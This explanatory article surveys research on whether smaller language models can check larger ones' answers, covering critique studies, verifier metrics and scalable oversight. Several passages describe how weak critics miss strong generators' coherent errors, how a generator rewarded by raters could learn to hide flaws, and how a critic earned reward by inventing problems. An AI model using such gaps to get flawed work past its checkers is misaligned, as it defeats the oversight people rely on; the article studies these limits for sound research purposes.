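# Can smaller AI models check the work of larger ones?

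## What does it mean for a smaller model to check a larger one?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers, so developers often give the question and answer to another language model and ask it to find errors. They use the result to filter out bad answers, to prompt a rewrite, to help a person decide whether to trust an answer, or to reward and penalise a model during training. They tend to pick a strong model for this. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, attribute this habit to the assumption that models that are better at solving a problem are also better at checking answers to it.

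A smaller checker costs less to run, and it may be the only kind of outside checker available for the most capable model of its day. The question is whether a model can usefully examine work it could not have produced.

### An answer and its critique

An example illustrates the basic vocabulary. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. One passage is a rambling story about a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders. It ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task was to summarise the story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, seen through the eyes of a child. The critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A revised summary put the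 kingdom in the video game Minecraft and changed almost nothing else.

The model that wrote the summary is the generator, and the model that examined it is the critic. A critic can give a verdict, which is a yes-or-no decision on whether the answer is correct (here, no, because it has a flaw). It can also write a critique, which explains what is wrong. The judge is whoever makes the final decision after reading the answer and any critiques. Here, the judge was a human contractor, who marked the critique as helpful. The model that rewrites the answer is the reviser.

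Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to do all of these tasks, but the tasks can also be split among models of different sizes. The study also had models rewrite summaries without seeing any critique. This comparison is called a no-critique control, and it matters because a model may improve an answer on a second try without help.

### Size, capability and relative strength

"Smaller" can refer to size, capability or relative strength. Size is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training; a "7B" model has seven billion. Capability is a model's score on the task at hand. Relative strength is the gap between the critic's capability and the generator's, so it describes a pair of models.

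Papers use these interchangeably because they usually rise together within a model family (models from one developer and training line that differ mainly in size). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy tended to rise with size in the families it tested. Within one family, parameter count is therefore a fairly good way to rank models without testing them.

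Parameter count is a poor way to rank models from different families, so researchers have used other measures. Saunders and colleagues used five models that had learned from different data, which made their parameter counts hard to compare. "Model scale" in their paper therefore means how well each model predicted the human-written examples after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues ranked models by pass rate, the share of 64 sampled attempts at each problem that reached the right final answer. This measure also works for GPT-4o, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise defined "weaker" by the share of problems a model solves alone. In one of their pairings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 28.8%, judges answers from its successor, Opus 4.6, which solves 60.5%. Opus 4.5 is clearly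 weaker on that task, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it is smaller. In two other experiments, the same 35-billion-parameter model is the weaker one when it judges a 122-billion-parameter model and the stronger one when a 4-billion-parameter model judges it.

A model with more parameters can even be the weaker one. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both writing and checking university-level mathematical proofs. At writing proofs for the doctoral-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2 out of 100, while Intern-S2-Preview, with 35 billion parameters, scored 16.7. The two were almost level at checking proofs, with combined scores of 47.9 and 46.4 respectively. That result may understate Intern-S2-Preview's ability as a checker, because Kong and colleagues used it to screen the proofs and kept the ones on which its verdicts wavered.

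Their results also show that producing proofs and checking them are separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 on the undergraduate proofs, second only to a version of GPT-5.5, yet it rejected only 37.9% of invalid proofs. GLM-5.2 scored 44.5 as a prover but rejected 66.9%. Since a weaker solver can be the better critic, a report that "a weak model caught a strong model's errors" means little unless we know which ability was used to rank the models.

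### Why checking can be easier than producing

Weak critics could be useful because, for many tasks, recognising a good answer takes less work than finding one. The clearest example is 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of many short clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true.

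Saunders and colleagues used such formulas as a test task. Their printed example has nine variables, *a* to *i*, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible assignments, and each additional variable doubles that number. In the worst case, the time taken by every known solving method also grows exponentially. The generator's answer set *g* to true and both *a* and *f* to false. The critique cited one clause that this assignment breaks, "(not *g*) or *f* or *a*". A judge can confirm this without knowing how to solve the formula, by looking up the three values. Since "not *g*", *f* and *a* are all false, the clause fails, and so does the whole answer.

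In complexity theory, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the same idea to define a critique as a claim about an answer together with a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique counts as valid only if a verifier with a fixed budget upholds it after examining the witness. In the 3-SAT example the witness is the broken clause, and for the Minecraft summary it would be the last two words of the story.

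The asymmetry also appears outside logic. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if another model points to a suspected bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models trained to check proofs. Reviewing an issue that had already been identified was easier than finding it from scratch, and models learned to review issues from fewer examples.

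How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task, and sometimes checking is just as hard or harder. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples across this range. A filled Sudoku grid takes moments to check, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often means adding them again, and an essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. Lu and colleagues divide their test tasks in a similar way. Sudoku and 3-SAT are much quicker to check than to solve, whereas checking an answer about natural science or general knowledge takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. They also put matrix multiplication in the second group, although a critic that knows the shortcut and uses it can check the product faster by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results.

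Wei adds that people can widen the gap by doing some work in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests can show whether code works without anyone having to read it. A small critic with such a tool may do better than a large one without it, which is another reason to ask what a critic was given before attributing its verdicts to its size.

### Where the argument stops

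John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample to the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Suppose the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from thinking about problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it supports the claim only for those problems.

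Several commenters replied that a checker need not accept every challenge. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the checker can ask for a simpler program or a proof. Many websites similarly accept text in a restricted format such as Markdown because confirming that arbitrary web code is harmless is too hard. Wentworth answered that this works poorly against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem fine but are not. That objection seems right, but it matters most when the generator has been under pressure to get past the critic, and less when its errors do not come from such pressure.

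The same discussion raises the distinction that matters most for critics, which is between confirming a flaw, finding one and showing that none exists. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. One commenter says it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security flaw but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. Another replies that confirming individual reports never establishes that no flaws remain, which is what the user wants to know.

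Suppose the generator in the 3-SAT example instead claims that *no* assignment satisfies the formula. If the claim is wrong, a single satisfying assignment refutes it, and a judge can confirm the refutation clause by clause. But to find that assignment, the critic must solve the problem the generator failed to solve. If the claim is right, nobody knows a general way for the critic to prove it briefly.

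In practice, the evidence that an answer has no flaws is that a search found none. On the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues stopped working on a proof once it had passed 64 separate checks. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if eight checks in a row find no fatal flaw. Repeating the check helps when the critic detects a flaw some of the time, but not when the critic can't detect it at all.

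Recognising a flaw can be hard even after someone points it out. In a jury trial, Wentworth notes, one lawyer may expose the hole in another's argument and the jury may still fail to see it. The commenter who disagreed with him had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once someone showed it to them. Both observations are informal. Saunders and colleagues describe a case where checking becomes circular, because judging a plan for climate change raises hard economic questions, and judging the answers to those may require predictions about the climate.

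How much a model's small size limits it depends on its role. A small judge that is given a good critique may only have to confirm the error it points out, but a small critic has to find the error itself, so its ability relative to the generator's matters more.

These limits matter for what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate. Common training methods depend on people, or models standing in for them, to rate a system's outputs. If raters miss a flaw, training can reward it. Saunders and colleagues proposed critics as a remedy. A person would only have to recognise valid critiques of an answer instead of evaluating the whole answer, and an answer would count as good if no critic could produce a critique that the person upholds. The proposal needs a critic able to find the flaws, but no stronger model exists to critique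 the most capable generator. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that checking the agents' solutions reliably has already become harder than producing them, partly because any automatic check only approximates what the user intended.

### The size grid

To find out what a critic's size does, an experiment has to separate it from the generator's size. The tool for this is a size grid, which pairs every critic with every generator. With three models it looks like this:

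| | Small generator | Medium generator | Large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small critic** | same model | critic is smaller | critic is smaller |
| **Medium critic** | critic is larger | same model | critic is smaller |
| **Large critic** | critic is larger | critic is larger | same model |

Each cell holds a measurement, such as the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. Each row shows how one critic performs as the generator grows, and each column shows how larger critics perform on the same answers. On the diagonal, each model checks its own work. In the cells above and to the right of the diagonal, the critic is the smaller model.

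Many studies of self-correction measure only the diagonal, where each model criticises its own answers. These results are hard to interpret alone because, as the critic gets better along the diagonal, so do the answers it must criticise, and their errors may become subtler. If the score stays flat, the critic may have improved as fast as the errors became harder to spot, or neither may have changed. Saunders and colleagues published an early grid of critics and generators, with the largest critic at the top, so their diagonal runs from lower left to upper right. Zhou and colleagues used the same 15 models as critics and generators, and tested all 225 combinations in each of three subject areas. They ordered both axes by pass rate, so one side of their diagonal holds the pairs in which the critic is less capable than the generator, though not always smaller.

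Comparisons within a full grid can still be unfair. Weak generators fail on easy and hard problems alike, while strong ones fail mostly on hard problems, so results for two generators may differ because their wrong answers come from different problems. To measure how often checkers rejected wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. To measure how often checkers accepted correct answers, they used only problems that every generator had answered correctly at least once.

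### Measuring a critic's verdicts

A critic can fail by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. Two rates keep these failures apart:

- **Acceptance rate** (*a*) = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers
- **Detection rate** (*d*) = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers

A critic's acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it approves, and its detection rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Most papers call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Neither is enough on its own to judge a critic. A critic that approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100% and a detection rate of zero. If the generator is right nine times in ten, that useless critic's verdicts are still 90% accurate.

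Verifier gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced, asks what the checking achieves:

- **Verifier gain** = accuracy among accepted answers − the generator's accuracy before checking

Take 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. A critic has an acceptance rate of 90% and a detection rate of 70%. It accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and loses 6. Of the 40 wrong answers it rejects 28 and lets 12 through. That leaves 66 accepted answers, 54 of them correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 82% and the verifier gain is about 22 percentage points. (The critic's verdicts are also right 82 times in 100, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.)

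If *p* is the generator's accuracy before checking, the general formula is:

accuracy among accepted answers = *pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

Subtracting *p* and simplifying gives:

verifier gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* + *d* − 1) ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

The gain from checking has the same sign as (*a* + *d* − 1), so checking helps only if the two rates add up to more than 100%. This means the critic must accept a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. A critic that accepts answers by coin toss provides no gain, however good or bad the generator is.

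The generator's accuracy also matters. If the same critic checks 100 answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 81 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers is 96%, a gain of only about 6 points because there were few errors to remove. If the stronger generator's errors are also harder to detect and the detection rate drops to 20%, the critic accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers and the gain shrinks to 1 point. A small gain may therefore reflect a poor critic, a good generator or both, and the separate rates are needed to tell which.

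Verifier gain also doesn't count the correct answers a critic rejects. If a critic accepted only one of the 100 answers, and that answer was correct, the gain would be 40 points even though the critic had rejected 59 other correct answers. This is tolerable when the generator can keep trying until an answer passes without using much compute, as Lu and colleagues had in mind, but much less so when each answer takes a lot of compute. Published gains are also not always directly comparable. Lu and colleagues use the share of correct answers among all those accepted across a dataset. Zhou and colleagues calculate that share for each problem and then average the results, using the generator's unchecked accuracy where the critic rejects every attempt.

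These formulas don't measure whether the critique is correct. If a critic rejects a wrong answer for a mistaken reason, the verdict still counts as a success. Kong and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 888 model-written proofs in which experts had marked the errors. When they counted a rejection only if the critic's reasons agreed with the experts' analysis, the average detection rate fell by 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of that model's correct rejections had mistaken or incomplete reasons. At that rate, 21 of the 28 rejections in the example above would come with a sound explanation.

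Training can encourage a critic to invent problems. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their critic for how close its score for a proof was to an expert's, and noticed that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof even if the problems it reported were made up. They then trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the critic's reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores remained equally accurate, but the ratings came from the same kind of model used to reward the critic in training.

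A smaller model may correctly reject a bad proof but point to a flaw that doesn't exist. This does no harm if only the verdict is used, to filter out bad proofs. But a reviser who acts on the criticism may change a sound step and leave the real error in place. A judge who checks the criticism will find that it is false, and may then accept the bad proof.

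## What did the first experiments that varied both sizes find?

When researchers first varied the two sizes separately, models could barely write a useful critique, so the critic only produced a score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues ran that experiment at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems written by people for the study, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, a kennel has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms, and the task is to work out how much food the kennel needs in a week. The answer is 147 kilograms. A model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the training problems, answered 49 because it calculated 5 × 7 for the shepherds and 2 × 7 for the bulldogs.

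### Picking the best of 100 solutions

Cobbe and colleagues trained a critic, which they called a verifier, to get better answers from the same generator. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. The researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained the verifier to predict the label. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, the verifier scored them, and the highest-scoring solution became the answer. The 6B model got the kennel problem right when a verifier chose among its solutions. Across the test set, a 6B generator with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain from using a verifier to a 30-fold increase in model size.

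The researchers then changed one size at a time. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the verifier, and a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification remained "remarkably effective" even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator.

This result is encouraging for small critics, but the scoring method accounts for part of it. The score is the share of problems for which the chosen solution is right, which depends heavily on the generator. A verifier that chose at random would score roughly the same as the generator alone, which is 20.6% for the fine-tuned 6B model and higher for the 175B model. The pair with the large generator therefore starts with an advantage unrelated to its verifier. The verifier's task is also fairly forgiving, because it only has to rank one correct solution first out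 of 100. It can misjudge many of the other 99 and never has to determine whether the top one is right.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often used "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly. They don't say which heuristics, but the kennel problem suggests one. The wrong solution never uses the number of shepherds or the amount a bulldog eats. A verifier could learn that solutions which ignore numbers in the question are usually wrong, and reject this one without doing any arithmetic. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on how little the verifier's size seemed to matter. If the suspicion is right, a small verifier might do well on one generator's typical mistakes but fail with a better generator that doesn't make them.

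The labels also had a weakness, because a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. In one of the published examples, a 175B verifier gave such a solution a low score. Its judgement was sound, but the score counted as an error.

There was also a limit to how much choice a small verifier could handle. The 6B verifier's results improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400, and then got worse. Extra candidates make it likelier that the pile contains a correct solution, but they also make it likelier that it contains a wrong one with a very high score. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier would rank above every correct one. The chance that a pile of *N* candidates contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 10% for 100 candidates, 33% for 400 and 96% for 3,200. (The one in 1,000 is invented;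 the real rate would vary from problem to problem.)

Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer gave some protection against the verifier's mistakes. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. Nobody had trained the generator to fool the verifier, but picking the top-scoring solution from enough candidates still turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Training a generator against a critic selects for such mistakes much more strongly.

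### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained five models on the same demonstrations of summarising and criticising, and asked the critics to explain what was wrong with a summary. Each cell of the grid gives the share of flawed summaries for which the critic wrote a critique that human labellers marked as helpful. A summary counted as flawed if a labeller had independently found something wrong with it.

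Helpful critiques became rarer along each row of the grid, where the critic stays the same and the generators get larger. The larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, even though the grid includes only summaries with a known flaw. Helpful critiques became more common up each column, where the generator stays the same and the critics get larger. Along the diagonal, where models critique their own summaries, larger models wrote helpful critiques more often than smaller models did.

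A little algebra shows what this means for a critic that is smaller than its generator. Let *H*(critic, generator) be the share of the generator's flawed summaries for which the critic writes a helpful critique. Then:

*H*(large, large) − *H*(small, small) = [*H*(large, large) − *H*(small, large)] − [*H*(small, small) − *H*(small, large)]

The left side is the improvement along the diagonal. The first bracket is how much better the large critic does than the small one on the large generator's summaries. The second is how much worse the small critic does on those summaries than on its own. Suppose the small model succeeds on 30% of its own flawed summaries but only 20% of the large model's, while the large model succeeds on 45% of its own. The improvement along the diagonal is then 15 points, which is the gain of 25 minus the loss of 10.

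OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short public summary of the study, describes the result as "scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing". This is encouraging for a model checking its own work, but the faster self-critique improves with size, the further behind a small critic falls. The small critic's shortfall against the large model (25 points in the example) equals the gain in self-critique from the small model to the large one, plus the small critic's loss from facing harder summaries. If the trends hold across the whole grid, the worst pairing is the smallest critic with the largest generator.

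It is uncertain how hard the summaries were to criticise, because the labellers decided which ones had flaws. They found no flaws in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models'. Better models may make fewer mistakes, or their mistakes may be easier to miss. In a separate experiment, labellers who saw eight critiques from the best model found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time, against 27% for labellers without help. On ordinary summaries by the same model, help raised the share in which labellers found any fault from 54% to 78%, though many of the additional faults were minor. The labellers who sorted summaries for the grid had no help, so they probably missed some flaws too, and those are the flaws a supervisor would most want a critic to find.

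The training data may also have affected the rows. It contained more critiques of larger models' answers than of smaller models', though Saunders and colleagues thought this made little difference. If the imbalance did matter, it would have given every critic extra training on the harder summaries, so the fall along each row would be steeper without it.

The researchers were cautious about the grid's diagonal, where each model critiqued its own answers. They repeated the self-critique test on four artificial tasks in which a program could check every critique, including 3-SAT and the addition of six-digit numbers. When the answer had a flaw to find, the trends were generally similar but less clear. The researchers concluded that they had "no strong reason" to think the improvement with size was fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning, in which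 a model learns from rewards for its outputs instead of imitating human examples. This matters because a generator rewarded for answers people approve of could learn to make its flaws less visible. A critic could also improve under the same kind of training, and the grid doesn't show which would improve faster.

### Flaws that models detect but do not explain

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They chose between two answers by the same model in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a labeller judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

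For summaries, the bare estimate picked the better answer more often. This is surprising, because in the second method a labeller could throw out a mistaken critique, whereas nobody corrected the estimates. The estimates' advantage was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

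A less interesting explanation is that a model may recognise a style of writing that tends to go with poor summaries, in which case there is no specific flaw for its critique to describe. The result depended on the task. Estimates also beat critiques on 3-SAT problems, but critiques did better on addition problems and a set of reading-comprehension questions.

Each model judged its own answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a small critic leaves unexplained about a larger model's work. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a critic's verdicts and critiques are equally good. A developer who only wants to filter out bad summaries can use the verdicts, but the same critic may be less useful to someone who needs an explanation to be convinced.

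### Maths, code and common misconceptions

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired five sizes of Google's PaLM-2, from XXS to L, as critics and generators on three kinds of task. The maths problems came from GSM8K. The coding problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. The factual questions came from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The critics had no special training in criticism. Each one saw a few worked examples, wrote an analysis of the answer and gave a verdict.

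Luo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. For maths and factual questions, they drew the wrong answers from the generator's most common mistake on each question. For code, they used programs that passed most of the tests but failed at least one. They also used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. A critic's accuracy is then the average of its acceptance rate for correct answers and its detection rate for wrong ones, so filtering with a critic that is 50% accurate gains nothing.

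On the combined answers of the three larger PaLM-2 generators, every PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 critic of medium size or smaller scored close to chance. PaLM-2-L did clearly better on maths and factual questions but scored only 54.14% on code. If its acceptance and detection rates on code were equal, filtering with it would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to about 54%.

The grid of PaLM-2 models gives a more detailed picture. Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller generators' answers, presumably because small models make more obvious mistakes. On the diagonal, the three tasks came apart:

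- **Maths:** larger models judged their own answers more accurately.
- **Factual questions:** models of every size did little better than chance on their own answers.
- **Code:** models of every size did poorly.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference between maths and factual questions lies in where the errors come from. One maths problem is to find the price of each razor when a pack of four costs $4, a second pack is free and the buyer has a $2 coupon. PaLM-2-L left out the free pack and answered 75 cents. The question contained all the information needed to catch the mistake, and when the researchers prompted the same model to criticise the answer, it identified the omission and gave the correct answer, 25 cents.

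If a model has learned something false, however, rereading the question won't correct it, because the same false belief is likely to make the wrong answer look right. Luo and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but it fits another of their results. PaLM-2-L beat chance at judging answers to factual questions overall, but not at judging its own, so its advantage must have come from judging the smaller models' answers. A larger model may have unlearned some of the smaller models' misconceptions. A smaller critic has no such advantage over a larger generator, and may also share its false beliefs.

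Code is also hard to judge because even expert programmers often struggle to tell whether a program is correct without running it, and these programs failed only in unusual cases. Luo and colleagues expected critics to do much better if they could run the code. The choice of problems may also explain part of the poor result. They dropped both the easiest and the hardest questions from the other two tasks, but HumanEval was too small for that, so they dropped only the easier exercises and kept the hardest.

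The selection also makes it risky to compare generators within the grid. Luo and colleagues favoured questions on which a generator was about equally likely to give the right answer or a wrong one. The questions chosen this way are probably harder when the generator is large, which could by itself lower a critic's accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that critics were less accurate on questions that models were uncertain about. They also scored only the critics' verdicts, not their reasons.

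### Three scores that measure different things

Two of these studies used GSM8K and seem to contradict each other about small critics. Cobbe and colleagues found a small verifier remarkably effective, while Luo and colleagues found that small critics were close to guessing. Cobbe's verifier had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions, and it chose among 100 ordinary attempts, most of which may have contained familiar mistakes. Luo's critics had seen five examples in a prompt and had to judge one answer at a time, and the researchers had picked the wrong answers for being convincing. With so many differences, the contrast is poor evidence about size, but it suggests that training can matter a great deal to a small critic, at least on problems like those it trained on.

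All three studies found that a larger critic tends to do better when the answers stay the same. They differ in what happens to the score when the generator improves:

| Study | What the critic produces | What the score counts | What a stronger generator does to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | A probability that a solution is correct | Problems where the top-scoring solution is right | Raises it, because more of the candidates are right |
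| Saunders and colleagues | A written critique | Flawed summaries that receive a helpful critique | Lowers it, because the flaws are harder to criticise |
| Luo and colleagues | An analysis and a verdict | Correct verdicts, with right and wrong answers in equal numbers | Changes it only if the answers become harder or easier to judge |

The same small critic can score higher on the first measure and lower on the second when it is paired with a better generator. Both results would be correct, because the first measure reflects the quality of the pair's final answer and the second reflects how well the critic explains the errors that remain.

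The experiments also scored false alarms differently. Saunders and colleagues required a critique every time and counted only flawed summaries in their grid, so a critic was not penalised for inventing problems in good ones. Luo and colleagues penalised false alarms, but used an average that gives the same score to a critic that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. The checking models in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment ranked answers rather than accepting or rejecting them. Researchers had to measure missed errors and false alarms separately to find out whether a small critic overlooks a strong generator's errors or objects to its correct answers. Zhou and colleagues did this in a larger grid in 2025.

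## What happens to a critic's accuracy as generators get stronger?

Stronger generators make fewer mistakes, but critics catch a smaller share of them. Zhou and colleagues measured both effects in their grid of 15 models: GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They used 2,347 maths problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions; 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects; and 901 multiple-choice problems that mostly test logical reasoning in ordinary language.

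Each critic judged eight of each generator's 64 attempts at every problem, four right and four wrong if the generator had produced enough of both. The critics were chat models with no special training in checking. They saw the problem and the answer but no answer key, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Wrong answers that pass

In most cases, the critics accepted more than 70% of correct answers whichever model had written them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest generators. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell as generators got stronger, and by much more than the acceptance rate rose. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so here a larger model failed to check a smaller but more capable one. The general pattern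 held in all three subject areas and for nearly every critic.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the maths test with a much larger critic, Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one of which told the critic to solve the problem before looking for mistakes. They also tried two critics that reason at length before answering. In every case, detection fell as generators got stronger, but it fell less for the critics that reasoned at length.

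### Are the problems just harder?

The researchers had two reasons to doubt that strong generators' errors are difficult to spot only because they come from difficult problems. The first is the matched set described earlier, which contains only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per generator, and they averaged the results of eight such draws. The 68% and the 17% therefore come from the same problems, with equal numbers of answers from each generator.

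The second reason is that difficulty had little to do with detection. Zhou and colleagues rated each problem by the average success rate of all 15 models and sorted the problems into four groups. Acceptance rates rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while detection rates showed no consistent trend. (The two critics that reason at length were an exception, as they caught more errors on easier problems.)

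The matched set doesn't protect against mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a critic that accepts it is scored as having missed one. This affects strong generators most, because they find the correct solution more often. Matching also keeps such problems in the test, since nearly every model will "fail" them at least once. The researchers rechecked answers that the automatic marking had rejected, using other marking programs and two language models, but all of these relied on the same key.

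Most of the fall is probably real rather than a result of errors in the answer key. As a rough check, suppose the critic still caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers and accepted every correct one. The measured rate would drop to 17% only if three-quarters of the answers marked wrong were actually right, because the critic would then flag 68% of the remaining 25%. That seems far too many for this model on these problems.

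Errors in answer keys could distort a critic's measured accuracy much more with today's best models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited answers that six physics benchmarks had marked as wrong and traced 63% of the cases to errors in the benchmarks. If 63% of a generator's "errors" were correct answers, a critic that caught 68% of the real errors would appear to catch only about 25%. Anyone repeating the grid with current frontier models would need to audit the answer keys first.

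### Mistakes that hang together

Zhou and colleagues think strong generators' errors are harder to catch because the reasoning around them is coherent. One of their examples is to find the probability that two people, each picking at random from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

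On one probability problem, Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one where the sum is odd. It then added up the probabilities of all of them, got 1, and concluded that the sum could never be odd. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 for itself. GPT-4o made a less obvious mistake. It overlooked the case where both people pick 2, did everything else correctly and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B called this answer logically sound and accepted it, although it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's answer.

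In a larger test of this idea, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and a missing final answer. These errors became less common as generators became more capable.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1-mini was also acting as a critic, so if strong generators' slips are harder to see, it would have reported fewer of them too. The analysis also compares different generators with one another. A more direct test would check whether critics miss a single generator's wrong answers more often when those answers are coherent.

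*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a reader judge if the answer is right. Across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose substantially with model size and further training, but the explanations became no more useful, and sometimes less, particularly when the answer was wrong. Rewriting the explanations in a different style made no difference, but adding relevant outside information helped. Polished writing therefore seems to be only a small part of why these answers are hard to judge.

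The other study used software tests, whose results fluent reasoning can't influence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found on three coding benchmarks that wrong programs from more capable generators were more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported the same for two benchmarks in 2024. A program that fails only on rare inputs passes tests that a cruder program would fail. So, at least for code, strong generators' errors are harder to detect even when the check can't be swayed by persuasive reasoning.

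Some critics give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the pass mark. Iyengar attributes the effect in these critics to that choice. If a stronger generator's answers all score higher, right and wrong alike, more wrong ones will reach a pass mark chosen for a weaker generator. Raising the mark can correct for this, but only if the developer measures the critic's errors again after changing the generator. The critics in Zhou's grid gave only a yes or a no, so there was no pass mark to adjust.

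### How many errors get through

A falling detection rate matters less if there are fewer errors to detect. The calculation below uses Qwen2.5-72B's two detection rates with invented accuracies for the generators, so it is only an illustration:

| Per 100 answers | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (assumed) | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 68% | 17% |
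| Wrong answers rejected | 34 | 3 |
| Wrong answers missed | 16 | 17 |

The stronger generator makes 30 fewer errors, but about as many go undetected because the critic misses 83% of them, up from 32%. The miss rate rises by a factor of about 2.6, so the generator has to cut its errors by more than that factor before fewer go undetected. Here, that would require an accuracy of about 81%.

The user is still better off with the stronger generator. If the critic accepts 95% of correct answers in both cases, about 25% of the answers it accepts from the weaker generator are wrong, compared with 18% for the stronger one. But the critic raises accuracy by only 2 points for the stronger generator, compared with 25 points for the weaker one. The example also assumes that the detection rates, which come from matched problems, apply to each generator's everyday mistakes.

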